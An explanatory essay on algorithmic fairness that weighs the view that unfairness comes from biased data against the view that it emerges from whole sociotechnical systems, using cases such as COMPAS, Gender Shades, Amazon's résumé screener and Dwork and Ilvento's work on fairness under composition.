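# Algorithmic unfairness as an emergent output of whole systems rather than a biased input

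## What does it mean to call unfairness an input or an output?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs that score, sort or serve people treat them fairly. Banks use such programs to decide on loans, employers to screen applicants, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Most now rely on machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in records of past cases and stores them as a model to apply to new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the field took off with a dispute over one such tool, COMPAS, which many US states and localities use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. COMPAS does not base its predictions on race, so the disparity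 must have had another source.

The most common explanation, the input view, is that unfair results come from bias already present in the data or in the people who supplied it. Suppose police officers have for years arrested Black residents more readily than white residents for the same conduct. The arrest records then overstate how often Black residents offend, a model trained on those records gives them higher risk scores, and judges who rely on the scores detain more of them. Abeba Birhane, in an entry on algorithmic bias for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that people blame data alone so often that "bias in, bias out" has become a slogan. Legal scholars have reasoned in the same way. Sonia Katyal's *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article, traces skewed results to training data that leave some groups out and to data from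 places that the authorities watch too closely.

In the rival output view, unfairness arises from interactions within a system, and finding it requires looking at what the system does to people. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021) state this view most fully in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*. They call automated decision-making "sociotechnical", meaning that people and technology shape one another so closely that neither explains the results alone. They write that unfairness "emerges as an undesired system output".

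When unfairness is called an output of a system, "system" means the model together with its data, the software around it, the people and organisation using it, and the people it affects. Engineers usually use "output" for the score, label or text that the model returns, which is better called the model output. In the output view, Dolata and colleagues use the word for outcomes, meaning what happens to people once the whole system has acted, such as a refused loan or a longer sentence.

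### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

The idea that a computer system can be biased without anyone's prejudice predates the machine-learning boom. *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, set out this idea and divided bias into three kinds by origin. Preexisting bias exists before the system, in social institutions or individuals' attitudes, and designers carry it into the software. For example, a loan-advice program that marks down applicants from poor or high-crime neighbourhoods repeats the old practice of redlining. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tools and from the effort to put human matters into a form a computer can handle. A database that matches organ donors with patients may show its results one screen at a time; if staff tend to choose from the first screen, patients on later screens lose out for no medical reason. Emergent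 bias appears only once people use the system in a real setting. A cash machine that relies on written instructions works well until a bank installs it in a neighbourhood where many people cannot read.

The input view covers little beyond preexisting bias. Dobbe, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making*, observed that most research on fairness in machine learning had the same limitation, and they reinterpreted technical and emergent bias for systems that learn from data. They treated technical bias as a problem of epistemology, meaning how designers arrive at and justify their claims about people. The problem arises when designers decide how to measure something, choose the features and type of model, pick the label the model learns to predict, and decide which errors to minimise. As an example of a measurement choice, Netflix replaced its five-star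 scale with likes, which changed how the service represented its viewers' tastes.

Arrest records, which Dobbe and colleagues use as an example of a doubtful label, show that one case can fall under two categories of the 1996 division. Police habits skew the records, which is preexisting bias. But a designer then has to decide to treat an arrest as a crime. That decision turns skewed records into skewed predictions, and it belongs under technical bias.

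Emergent bias later came to be explained in terms of feedback. Dobbe and colleagues describe a decision maker that acts on an environment, observes the response, and may update its model before acting again. For example, a police department sends out patrols, the patrols record crimes, and the records guide the next patrols. This is a feedback loop, a process in which a system's decisions shape the data that guide its later decisions. Friedman and Nissenbaum originally had in mind a fixed machine in a world that changes through new knowledge, users or values, but in a feedback loop the machine's own decisions help change the world. The cash machine example involves no loop, so feedback is better understood as one form of emergent bias than as its definition.

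### What "emergent" can mean

Writers on fairness use "emergent" in at least three senses, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

In Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense, a bias is emergent if it arises only once a system is in use. Such a bias can still lie in a single component. For example, the camera in a face-recognition gate might lose sensitivity after a year and begin to fail on darker skin. An engineer would then find the failure by testing the camera on its own, even though it was not there at installation.

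"Emergent" can also describe a property that belongs to the whole and can't be found by examining any part alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the examples of ant colonies and flocking birds, where interaction among the parts produces behaviour that no single part has. Safety engineers, following Nancy Leveson, have long thought about accidents this way. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her approach to AI systems, which it defines as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together, and treats safety as a property that arises across all of them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) concludes that an investigator can determine whether a system is safe only by examining all its components working together in their environment. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses a slightly weaker definition, in which an emergent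 property is simple to describe at the level of the system and needlessly complicated to describe at the level of the components. The same paper anticipates the objection that a large general-purpose model does nearly everything by itself, which leaves few parts to interact. It replies that such a model only looks like one part and in fact combines many components, inputs and human choices.

The most demanding sense concerns prediction. The philosopher C. D. Broad held in 1925 that the characteristic properties of certain wholes cannot be deduced, even in theory, from complete knowledge of their parts in isolation or in other arrangements. Dolata and colleagues come close to this when they write that nobody can derive how the overall system works from the structure or internal processes of its components. If they meant it in Broad's full sense, even testing every part before launch would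 reveal very little. But their paper also includes a diagram of a system that advises on early release from prison. In it, a higher income lowers the predicted risk, which makes early release more likely, and early release in turn improves the chance of a higher income. They recommend such diagrams for detecting feedback loops. That advice makes sense only if someone who knows the parts and their connections can foresee at least some of the results.

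The cash machine shows how the senses differ. Its bias arises in use and belongs to no single part, since neither written instructions nor a neighbourhood's level of literacy is a fault in itself. Yet anyone who had visited the neighbourhood could have predicted the trouble. The output view needs the sense that concerns location, so from here on "emergent" means belonging to the whole and not found by examining any part alone. The view does not need unpredictability and is more plausible without it.

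### Model output, outcome and the common metrics

If unfairness can be a property of the whole system, a test of the model alone may miss it. A summary of research on audit studies, published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, gives the example of an unfair hiring manager, who can ignore the candidates that a "fair" algorithm suggests. Similarly, Albright found that judges with discretion imposed cash bail against risk-based recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on algorithmic fairness.

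Fairness metrics, the usual measurements of unfairness, help show how much a test can miss. Each one is a statistic that compares a system's results between groups. The table below describes an invented employer whose model recommends applicants for interview. "Suitable" means that the applicant would in fact do the job well.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable, recommended (true positives) | 40 | 16 |
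| Suitable, not recommended (false negatives) | 10 | 4 |
| Unsuitable, recommended (false positives) | 10 | 16 |
| Unsuitable, not recommended (true negatives) | 40 | 64 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Selection rate | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 16/80 = 20% |
| False negative rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/32 = 50% |

The selection rate is the share of all applicants whom the model recommends. The false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it recommends, and the false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants it does not recommend. Precision is the share of recommended applicants who are suitable. These rates are easy to confuse because their denominators differ. In group B, the 16 unsuitable applicants whom the model recommends are 20% of all unsuitable applicants, which is the false positive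 rate, and 50% of all recommended applicants.

Each metric gives a candidate definition of fairness. Let R be 1 if the model recommends an applicant and 0 otherwise, let S be 1 if the applicant is suitable and 0 otherwise, and let G be the applicant's group. P(A | B) is the probability of A among people for whom B is true.

Equal selection rates, which specialists call demographic parity or statistical parity:

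P(R = 1 | G = A) = P(R = 1 | G = B)

Equal error rates, or equalized odds, which require two equations at once:

P(R = 1 | S = 0, G = A) = P(R = 1 | S = 0, G = B)

P(R = 0 | S = 1, G = A) = P(R = 0 | S = 1, G = B)

Equal precision, or predictive parity:

P(S = 1 | R = 1, G = A) = P(S = 1 | R = 1, G = B)

The invented model has exactly equal error rates but fails the other two definitions. Such conflicts between metrics arise when groups differ in their share of suitable people. The table also assumes that the employer knows how rejected applicants would have done the job, which real employers don't learn.

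Now suppose the manager interviews everyone the model recommends from group A but only every second person it recommends from group B. The manager then interviews 50 people from group A and 16 from group B, and 8 of those 16 are suitable. The employer has now passed over 20% of the suitable people in group A and 60% of those in group B. The table stays the same because it describes the model's output. An auditor who tested only the model would correctly report equal error rates.

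Unequal error rates in a model's output do not always lead to an unfair outcome. If a risk tool has more false positives among Black inmates than among white inmates, the Stanford entry explains, this seems unfair to the Black inmates when a high score means prison, but not when it brings access to a helpful service. The scores and error rates are the same in both cases, and only what officials do with them differs. Dobbe and colleagues argue more generally that metrics that record only a fixed relationship between the data, the model and its output can be identical in situations that call for completely different judgements of fairness.

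A metric that differs between groups does not by itself establish unfairness. Some philosophers treat their preferred metric as part of what fairness is. Others, including the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, treat a difference in the balance of errors as a sign that something may be wrong, but think the difference still needs an explanation.

### One thesis, three claims

Dolata and colleagues reached their position by reviewing 310 articles on algorithmic fairness and identifying the assumptions behind them. They did not run an experiment, so their paper provides an argument and an overview of the field, and the evidence has to come from particular cases. The thesis also combines claims that need different kinds of evidence to test.

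In one sense, calling unfairness an output is a causal claim that it arises from the interaction of data, technology and people. Dolata and colleagues list information as one source of unfairness, alongside the technology, the dealings between people and technology, and the wider environment. They allow that COMPAS may have learned a racial pattern from past law enforcement decisions, but they reject the search for a single bad actor, whether human or machine. The Stanford entry on algorithmic fairness gives an example from Lambrecht and Tucker, who studied an advertisement for careers in science and technology. The advertiser meant to reach men and women equally, but the advertisement reached more men. Lambrecht and Tucker hypothesized that other advertisers, who value women's attention as shoppers, had outbid it. If they are right, the skew came from an auction in which no firm need have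 wanted to keep women out of science.

A defender of the input view could answer that the higher price of women's attention is itself a fact about society, which the auction took in like any other data. That answer has some force, but if every social fact counts as a biased input, no case could be evidence against the input view, and the view no longer helps anyone find the source of the unfairness. The causal claim is worth arguing over only if "bias already present" means something an investigator could have found in the data or in the people who supplied it.

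Another claim, about measurement, is that investigators should examine outcomes and not look only for biases listed beforehand. Dolata and colleagues criticise the "explicitness assumption", the belief that designers can know from the start which prejudices are relevant and which groups need protection. A known-bias audit, which tests for disparities on characteristics listed in advance, such as sex or race, depends on that belief. It will miss harm to a subgroup that nobody thought to list, such as women over 50 in one district. Dolata and colleagues conclude that "an audit against all possible biases would be necessary", but don't explain how anyone could carry one out. A more modest alternative is an open-ended audit, which searches for disparities that nobody listed in advance but is not expected to find them all.

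The measurement claim does not depend on the causal one. Even if biased data caused every unfair outcome, an investigator might still do best to start with outcomes, because the bias in the data may be hard to see until it has hurt someone. The two halves are also separable, since an employer could measure outcomes by tracking who gets interviews while checking only for differences by sex and race.

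The output view's last claim, about specification, is that no definition of fairness fixed in advance is enough, because the right notion of fairness depends on the state of the whole system and may change with it. A fairness specification consists of a metric, a list of groups and a threshold, all chosen before anyone uses the system, such as a rule that women's selection rate must be at least 80% of men's. The specification claim could be true of a system with flawless data and few interacting parts, if the people concerned disagree about what fairness requires. It could also be false while the causal claim is true, since an organisation might write its specification in terms of outcomes and hold the entire system to it. Safety engineering, from which the output view takes much of its vocabulary, works in roughly that way. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes a method in which engineers start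 from a defined set of losses and look for every path by which the system could reach them. The specification claim is persuasive mostly because people agree much less readily on what counts as an unfair interview list than on whether a plane crash is a loss.

### The output view in a working toolkit

Fairlearn, a free software library for assessing and improving the fairness of AI systems, adopts part of this thesis. Its guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, defines unfair behaviour by the harm it does to people, not by its causes or intentions, because the causes are often hard to separate. Societal bias in the data, too few records about some group and features of the system itself can all produce unfairness, and they often make one another worse. The guide also avoids the words "bias" and "debiasing" when it describes what the software does. Fairlearn therefore accepts the measurement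 claim, or at least its emphasis on outcomes, but takes no particular position on the causal claim. In the project's paper, *Fairlearn*, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues (2023) add that nobody can fully "de-bias" a system or guarantee its fairness, and that the right response is sometimes not to deploy it.

The guide distinguishes four types of harm and describes the list as incomplete. Allocation harms occur when a system withholds opportunities or resources, and quality-of-service harms occur when it works less well for some people than for others. The third type is stereotyping, and the fourth is erasure, in which a system behaves as if a group did not exist. The software deals mainly with allocation and quality of service because those are the easiest to measure.

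The software also usually measures something narrower than the definition. Its main assessment tool, MetricFrame, takes a metric and three columns of data containing the true labels, the model's predictions, and the "sensitive features" that sort people into groups. Given the invented employer's table, Fairlearn would report a gap of 18 percentage points in selection rates and no gap in error rates. It would report the same figures after the manager had halved group B's interviews, because the manager's choices appear in none of the three columns. A careful user could replace the predictions with the interview decisions, and the gap in selection rates would then be 34 points. But the user would still need a column assigning each applicant to group A or B, so somebody must have thought of those groups beforehand.

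## How much of the problem does biased data explain?

The input view has a plausible mechanism, which is easiest to see when records leave out part of a group. Suppose a bank has records of 200 borrowers from one group, half of whom repaid, and then loses four-fifths of the records of those who repaid. That leaves 100 defaults and 20 repayments. A model trained to make the fewest errors on these records can reject the entire group and be wrong only 20 times in 120. It will probably do so unless it has good information for telling the borrowers apart. The bank may not notice, because the model looks accurate on the remaining records.

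Blum and Stangl (2020) studied data bias of this kind and proved that, under a range of assumptions about how the data became skewed, requiring equal false negative rates across groups lets training recover the most accurate rule possible. They also considered reweighting the data, a remedy that Amsterdam later tried on a model for checking welfare applications. Their proof supports the input view's diagnosis, since an identifiable defect in the data causes the problem. But the problem can be corrected without better data, because the requirement changes how the model learns from the old records.

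### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

The best-known case is software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, suspected that tests on the standard photo collections missed its failures. In one widely used collection, 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and in another only 4.4% were women with darker skin. The researchers therefore gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist graded each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the three darkest grades counted as "darker". In April and May 2017, the researchers ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

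The table gives the error rates they found. Its last column comes from a follow-up audit in August 2018, which used the same portraits.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone | Gap between best and worst group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% | 3.6 points |
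| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% | 16.7 points |

The companies' documentation did not identify their training data, so the link to data was an inference. Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out one alternative, that the African portraits were worse photographs. The South African portraits were comparable to the European ones in resolution and included many people of each skin type, and all of Microsoft's errors on them involved darker-skinned women. The researchers suggested that darker skin may be associated with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs.

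The companies' response to the first audit is the best evidence that repairing data works. All three released new versions within seven months, and the largest improvement was for darker women. Amazon and Kairos, which that audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker women in August 2018. Microsoft said it had cut its error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. It had expanded its training and benchmark data and collected more photographs with skin tone, gender and age in mind. But it had also improved the classifier, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed.

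The size of the remaining gap also depended on which answers were counted, a choice that had nothing to do with training data. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker women on its own replication of the benchmark, but it counted only the answers in which its model was more than 99% confident. The follow-up audit found an error rate of 16.97%.

These figures are now out of date. IBM left the face-recognition market in 2020, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature that guesses gender. Face recognition, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, is still widely used. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms and found that false positive rates were 10 to 100 times as high for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm. The best algorithms have since become far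 more accurate, but NIST's tests still find that false positives are more common for some groups than for others.

### Amazon's résumé screener

The face-analysis data lacked certain people, but data can also contain a preference, as it did for Amazon's experimental recruiting tool. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, reported for Reuters that a team had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from résumés the company had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. According to the extract in Super Punch (2018), the tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers'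 résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

The most likely explanation for the penalty on the word "women's" is that Amazon's models learned from the company's past choices and that those choices had favoured men. A shortage of women's résumés does not fully explain the penalty, because a word counts against applicants only if people who used it did worse on whatever the model was learning to predict. If women had been a tenth of applicants but had done as well as men on that measure, the word would have carried no penalty.

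Amazon's attempted repair was much less successful than Microsoft's. The company made the programs neutral to the particular terms it had found, but other words could still stand in for sex. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this as the reason Amazon had abandoned the tool by early 2017. The technology was also returning results almost at random, according to Arab News (2018), which carried the same Reuters story.

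General-purpose language models, which employers can now use to screen applicants, show a different pattern of bias. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. On average, the models scored women above similarly qualified men, and Black men below similarly qualified white men. The result for women is the opposite of what Amazon's case and the long record of discrimination against women in hiring would suggest.

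### The argument over the upsampler

In June 2020, a picture of Barack Obama started a public argument about whether data is to blame for algorithmic bias. PULSE, a research program that sharpens blurred portraits, had turned a blurred but recognisable picture of Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) recounts that he added that the same system trained on photographs from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, disputed that bias comes only from data.

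The two were partly arguing about different claims. According to Andrey Kurenkov's account in The Gradient, *Lessons from the PULSE Model and Discussion* (2020), LeCun answered that his tweet was about this one case and that he had not written "only". But he maintained that data is the main source of bias in most modern systems and the best place to fix it. This is a moderate form of the input view, and evidence about PULSE is relevant to it.

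PULSE sharpens a blurry photo of a face by searching for a realistic face that matches the photo when blurred. It searches among faces generated by StyleGAN, a model that turns lists of numbers into realistic faces. Many different faces match, so PULSE does not recover the lost detail. The face it returns depends on which faces StyleGAN has learned to make and how PULSE searches among them.

There is some evidence for both causes. PULSE's developers blamed racially imbalanced training data, and *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that a version trained on more varied data got race right between 79% and 90% of the time. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the artist Mario Klingemann used the same StyleGAN model and the same blurred picture of Obama but started the search from different random points, and got more faces that were not white. He tried this on only one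 picture and didn't measure how often it would work, so the evidence for LeCun's view is better measured. But Klingemann's faces show that the model could still produce a darker-skinned match and that PULSE's search had failed to find one.

### When biased decisions favour the people they were biased against

The slogan "bias in, bias out" goes further than LeCun did by implying that a model will be biased against the same people as the humans who produced its data were. Rambachan and Roth (2019) proved in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that this is not always true, and that the opposite happens in one common situation.

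Their main example is a police officer deciding whether to search pedestrians for contraband. The officer considers facts that go into the record, such as age and place, and also behaviour that does not. The officer searches a person if

p ≥ c − τR

Here p is the chance, given everything the officer can see, that the person is carrying contraband, and c is the burden of a search relative to the value of a find. R is 1 if the person is Black and 0 otherwise, and τ measures the officer's bias. A larger τ means a lower threshold for searching Black pedestrians. The records show whether someone was carrying contraband only if officers searched them, which statisticians call the selective labels problem.

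Suppose that in two groups, A and B, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the true average risk is 0.5 in both. Let c be 0.5 and let τ be 0.2 against group B. Officers then search members of A above 0.5 and members of B above 0.3. The average of an even spread from t to 1 is (1 + t)/2, so the share of searches that find something is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75 in group A and (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 in group B. If the records contain nothing else of use, a model can only learn one number for each group:

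| What the model learns to predict | Whose records it uses | Group A | Group B | Group that looks riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | People whom officers searched | 0.75 | 0.65 | A |
| The officer's decision to search | Everyone | 0.50 | 0.70 | B |
| A search that found contraband | Everyone | 0.375 | 0.455 | B |

A model that learns from the results of searches rates the over-searched group as less risky. Officers searched members of A only when they looked quite suspicious, but searched many members of B who were unlikely to be carrying anything. If the police automated their searches with a threshold of 0.7, they would search everyone in A and nobody in B. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that as the officers' bias, τ, rises, predicted risk for the group they are biased against falls or stays the same, while the prediction for the other group does not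 change. Reducing the officers' bias would therefore make this model assign higher risk to Black pedestrians.

The reversal disappears if the model is trained to predict whether officers search someone. Officers searched 70% of group B and 50% of group A, so this model rates B as riskier, and more so as the bias grows. The same happens if someone treats every unsearched person as having carried nothing, as in the last row. Each figure in that row is the share of the group searched times the share of those searches that succeeded (0.5 × 0.75 for A and 0.7 × 0.65 for B).

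Microsoft's announcement quoted one of its researchers, Hanna Wallach, as saying that systems trained to mimic decisions made in a biased society will "necessarily reproduce its biases". Rambachan and Roth's result is consistent with her claim for models that mimic decisions. It is also consistent with the explanation that Amazon's screener copied past choices, and with the standard account of arrest records, in which anyone the police did not arrest counts as innocent.

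The reversal also occurs when prejudice produces fewer records about a group. Suppose a manager hires members of A whose expected productivity is above 0.5 but members of B only above 0.7, with productivity again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The people hired average 0.75 in A and 0.85 in B, so a model trained on their performance rates applicants from B higher. The true average is still 0.5 in both groups, so the model overestimates applicants from B by more than it would if the manager were fair, and this error favours them.

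To test the theory on realistic records, Rambachan and Roth used data from New York City's stop-and-frisk programme for 2008 to 2013, which covers more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that had led to a search and hid the officer's stated reason from the final model, to stand in for unrecorded behaviour. They then "undid" some of the searches so that Black pedestrians made up 80% to 95% of those remaining. As this artificial bias grew, a model trained on contraband placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half, while models trained on the search decision placed more there. The simulation confirms the mechanism, but because the bias was artificial, it doesn't show how often real models reverse bias.

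The theorem also holds only under demanding conditions. Officers must record honestly what they find, since planted or ignored evidence would bring the prejudice back into the label. They must respond to useful information that the model lacks, and their bias must take the form of a lower threshold for one group rather than, for example, a worse ability to judge its members. The model must know people's race or be able to infer it from other features. If it can infer race only imperfectly, the effect can go in either direction. Few developers could be sure of meeting all these conditions. Even so, the result shows that we can't infer the direction of a model's bias from the prejudice of the people behind its data.

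### Medical costs and medical need

In Rambachan and Roth's example, the data contain a biased selection of people. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where the result could be unfair even if the records were accurate and complete. US hospitals and insurers used a commercial tool to find patients who needed extra care, such as more nursing attention and appointments. The tool did not use race. It predicted how much each patient would cost the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

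The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital with the patients' actual health. At the 97th percentile, the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Equally sick patients should have had equal scores. If they had, the Black share of automatically enrolled patients would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. The scores differed because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly due to poorer access to care.

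The tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have found little wrong. *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?*, an article in The Gradient, treats a measurement as biased only in relation to what it is supposed to measure. The hospital's figures were a poor measure of need, even though they measured spending fairly.

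Both sides of the debate can cite this case. Defenders of the input view can say that the data reflected an existing inequality, since less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Others can answer that the records were accurate and the harm came from combining them with a decision to treat cost as need. The remedy favours this second reading. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, although the patients' records and the inequality behind them had not changed. But Friedman and Nissenbaum's category of technical bias already covers a badly chosen label, and someone who knew about unequal access to care could have spotted this one from the design. The case is therefore evidence against blaming data alone, but it does not establish that the unfairness was emergent.

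### Can an algorithm itself be biased?

Stinson argues that algorithms themselves can be biased. Many computer scientists accept that designers choose labels badly but still regard the algorithm as neutral mathematics. Stinson argues that this view relies on an ambiguity, because "algorithm" can mean pure arithmetic or logic, which cannot be biased, or a whole automated decision system, which obviously can be. Stinson's claim concerns a meaning between these two, a set of rules for carrying out a particular task.

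One of Stinson's examples is alphabetical order. In 2020, school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes by surname and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. In US census data, 6.8% of people who identify as Asian or Pacific Islander have surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identify as white. The list of names was accurate, so correcting the data could not have prevented the delay.

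Stinson also describes an exam hall in which the same sorting put about 80 students with Z surnames together, all but one of them Asian. The hall was as good as the others, so no one lost anything. This comparison makes it hard to say that the rule is biased by itself. The harm in Toronto required the rule, the distribution of surnames and the shortage of teachers. That fits the output view better than the claim that algorithms are another place where bias resides. The Toronto case does show that an unfair result can occur without faulty data or a prejudiced person.

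Researchers can also test how much the data explain by changing a model while keeping its training data the same. Developers often compress a model so that it will run on a phone, for instance by pruning, which deletes the connections that matter least to its answers. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) pruned models that had learned to recognise blond hair from photographs of celebrities. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the extra errors fell disproportionately on kinds of people the photographs rarely showed, such as blond men, who made up less than 1% of the training set. Two developers with identical data can therefore release models that treat a minority differently, and overall accuracy would not reveal the difference. The data still matter here, since rarity in the photographs largely determined who was affected by the extra errors.

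Software around a model can have a similar effect. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program looks up documents and adds them to the user's question. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) compared the text that one language model, Llama-3-8B, produced with and without retrieved documents. The overall score for biased sentiment fell from 4.91 to 4.26 when the documents came from a Wikipedia collection and to 3.86 when they came from a collection of web pages. However, the score for negative sentiment about religion rose from 3.15 to 9.32 with the Wikipedia documents and did not change with the web pages. Retrieved documents are also data, but the model was not trained on them, and no one would have predicted any of these changes by inspecting its training set.

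### Which failures the input view predicts

The input view works well when someone could find the defect by inspecting the data before any model existed. Examples include a collection of photographs with hardly any darker-skinned women and a file of hiring decisions that favoured men. Developers can then use the view to identify who is likely to suffer and a sensible first repair. Such cases are common enough that inspecting the data is worthwhile for almost any developer.

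The biased-data explanation predicts the direction of harm poorly when the data include outcomes only for people someone selected. It also does not predict differences between models trained on the same data, or harm from using accurate records to measure the wrong thing.

The search example also shows why nobody can say in general what percentage of unfairness comes from data. If officers had applied the same threshold of 0.5 to both groups, the groups would have had equal scores whichever label the model learned. The bias that officers introduced into the data was therefore necessary for any disparity. But given that bias, the choice of label determined which group was harmed, since group B's score was 0.10 below group A's under one label and 0.20 above it under another.

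## How can components that look fair combine into an unfair system?

In the police example, an investigator could have found a faulty part, because the officers held the two groups to different standards. Unfairness can also arise when every part passes its own fairness test. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) began the mathematical study of this problem. Composition means combining several decision rules into one system, for instance by making them compete or by requiring people to pass each in turn.

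Their main definition of fairness compares individuals rather than groups. For each task, someone specifies how much any two people differ in ways that matter for that task, on a scale from 0 to 1. A decision rule is fair if no two people's chances of a favourable decision differ by more than that amount:

|p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Let p(u) and p(v) be the chances that two people, u and v, see an advertisement, and let D(u, v) measure how different the two people are. For a job advertisement, D is 0 if they are equally suited to the job, so they must have the same chance of seeing it. A seller of household goods needs a different D, since people equally suited to a job may not be equally likely to buy a pushchair.

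### Two advertisers and one slot

Suppose a web page has room for one ad and shows the one with the highest bid. An employer bids $1 for every visitor. A household-goods company bids $1.50, but only for likely customers, who include 60% of the women and 20% of the men who visit. The company wins whenever it bids, so the job ad reaches 40% of the women and 80% of the men, even though the employer bids the same for both.

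In general, let p be the chance that the company bids for a person and p′ the chance that the employer does. The person sees the job ad with probability (1 − p)p′. Two people who are equally suited to the job have the same p′, but they see the ad equally often only if p is also the same. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks that distinguish between people at all, there are individually fair rules that become unfair when they compete, whatever method decides the winner. But competition doesn't always have this effect. If the company had bid for 40% of each sex, the job ad would have reached 60% of each.

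The job ad can be affected in this way even when the other company's rule is fair. Dwork and Ilvento accept that it is debatable whether sellers of household goods should bid more for women, but they point out that sellers of maternity clothes are clearly justified in doing so, and the effect on the job ad is the same.

They also found a repair that leaves both rules unchanged. The page first draws lots to decide which advertiser may bid, and only then looks at the visitor. With equal odds, the example becomes:

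| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad, highest bidder wins | 40% | 80% |
| Job ad, lottery first | 50% | 50% |
| Household ad, highest bidder wins | 60% | 20% |
| Household ad, lottery first | 30% | 10% |
| No ad, lottery first | 20% | 40% |

The price is that the page sometimes shows nothing, because the company may win the lottery and not want the visitor.

A cruder repair can hide the problem. The employer could bid for only half of the men, so that the job ad reached 40% of each sex and a check would show no difference between the sexes. But if the women the company bids for are exactly those with young children, the job ad reaches none of them and all of the remaining women. Dwork and Ilvento describe a similar case in which the employer bids more for women and wins only those whom the other advertiser values less. The employer might never notice, since its data rarely show who is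 a parent and the law may forbid it to ask.

### Chains, queues and repeated applications

An outcome can also depend on more than one decision rule. For example, a student may need both a place and financial aid to attend a college. Suppose that 100 students from each of two groups apply, the admissions office accepts 50 from each group, and the aid office funds 50 from each. If 40 students in group A get both but only 10 in group B do, four times as many students from A can attend. Each office selects the two groups at equal rates, but the offices' choices overlap more in group A, and neither office can detect this from its own figures.

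The order of decisions can also make a system unfair. An employer may judge every candidate by the same standard but interview them as they apply and stop once the job is filled. Friends of current staff tend to hear about the job first, so they have a better chance of being hired. Dwork and Ilvento propose judging the candidates in random order.

People who apply to several places usually need only one to accept them. If they make n independent applications, each with a chance p of success, the probability of at least one acceptance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Two students with chances of 10% and 20% at every college therefore have chances of 41% and 67% of getting into at least one after five applications. The gap between them grows from 10 percentage points to 26, which is more than the definition allows if they differ by only 0.1 in merit. With enough applications the gap shrinks again, because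 almost everyone gets in somewhere.

Some failures of this kind matter little. In one of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success, while half of the other group has a 50% chance and half is certain to succeed. Both groups average 75% on a single application, but the average chance of at least one success in two applications is 93.75% for the first group and 87.5% for the second. Dwork and Ilvento regard this gap as a technicality because the second application brings individuals' chances closer together.

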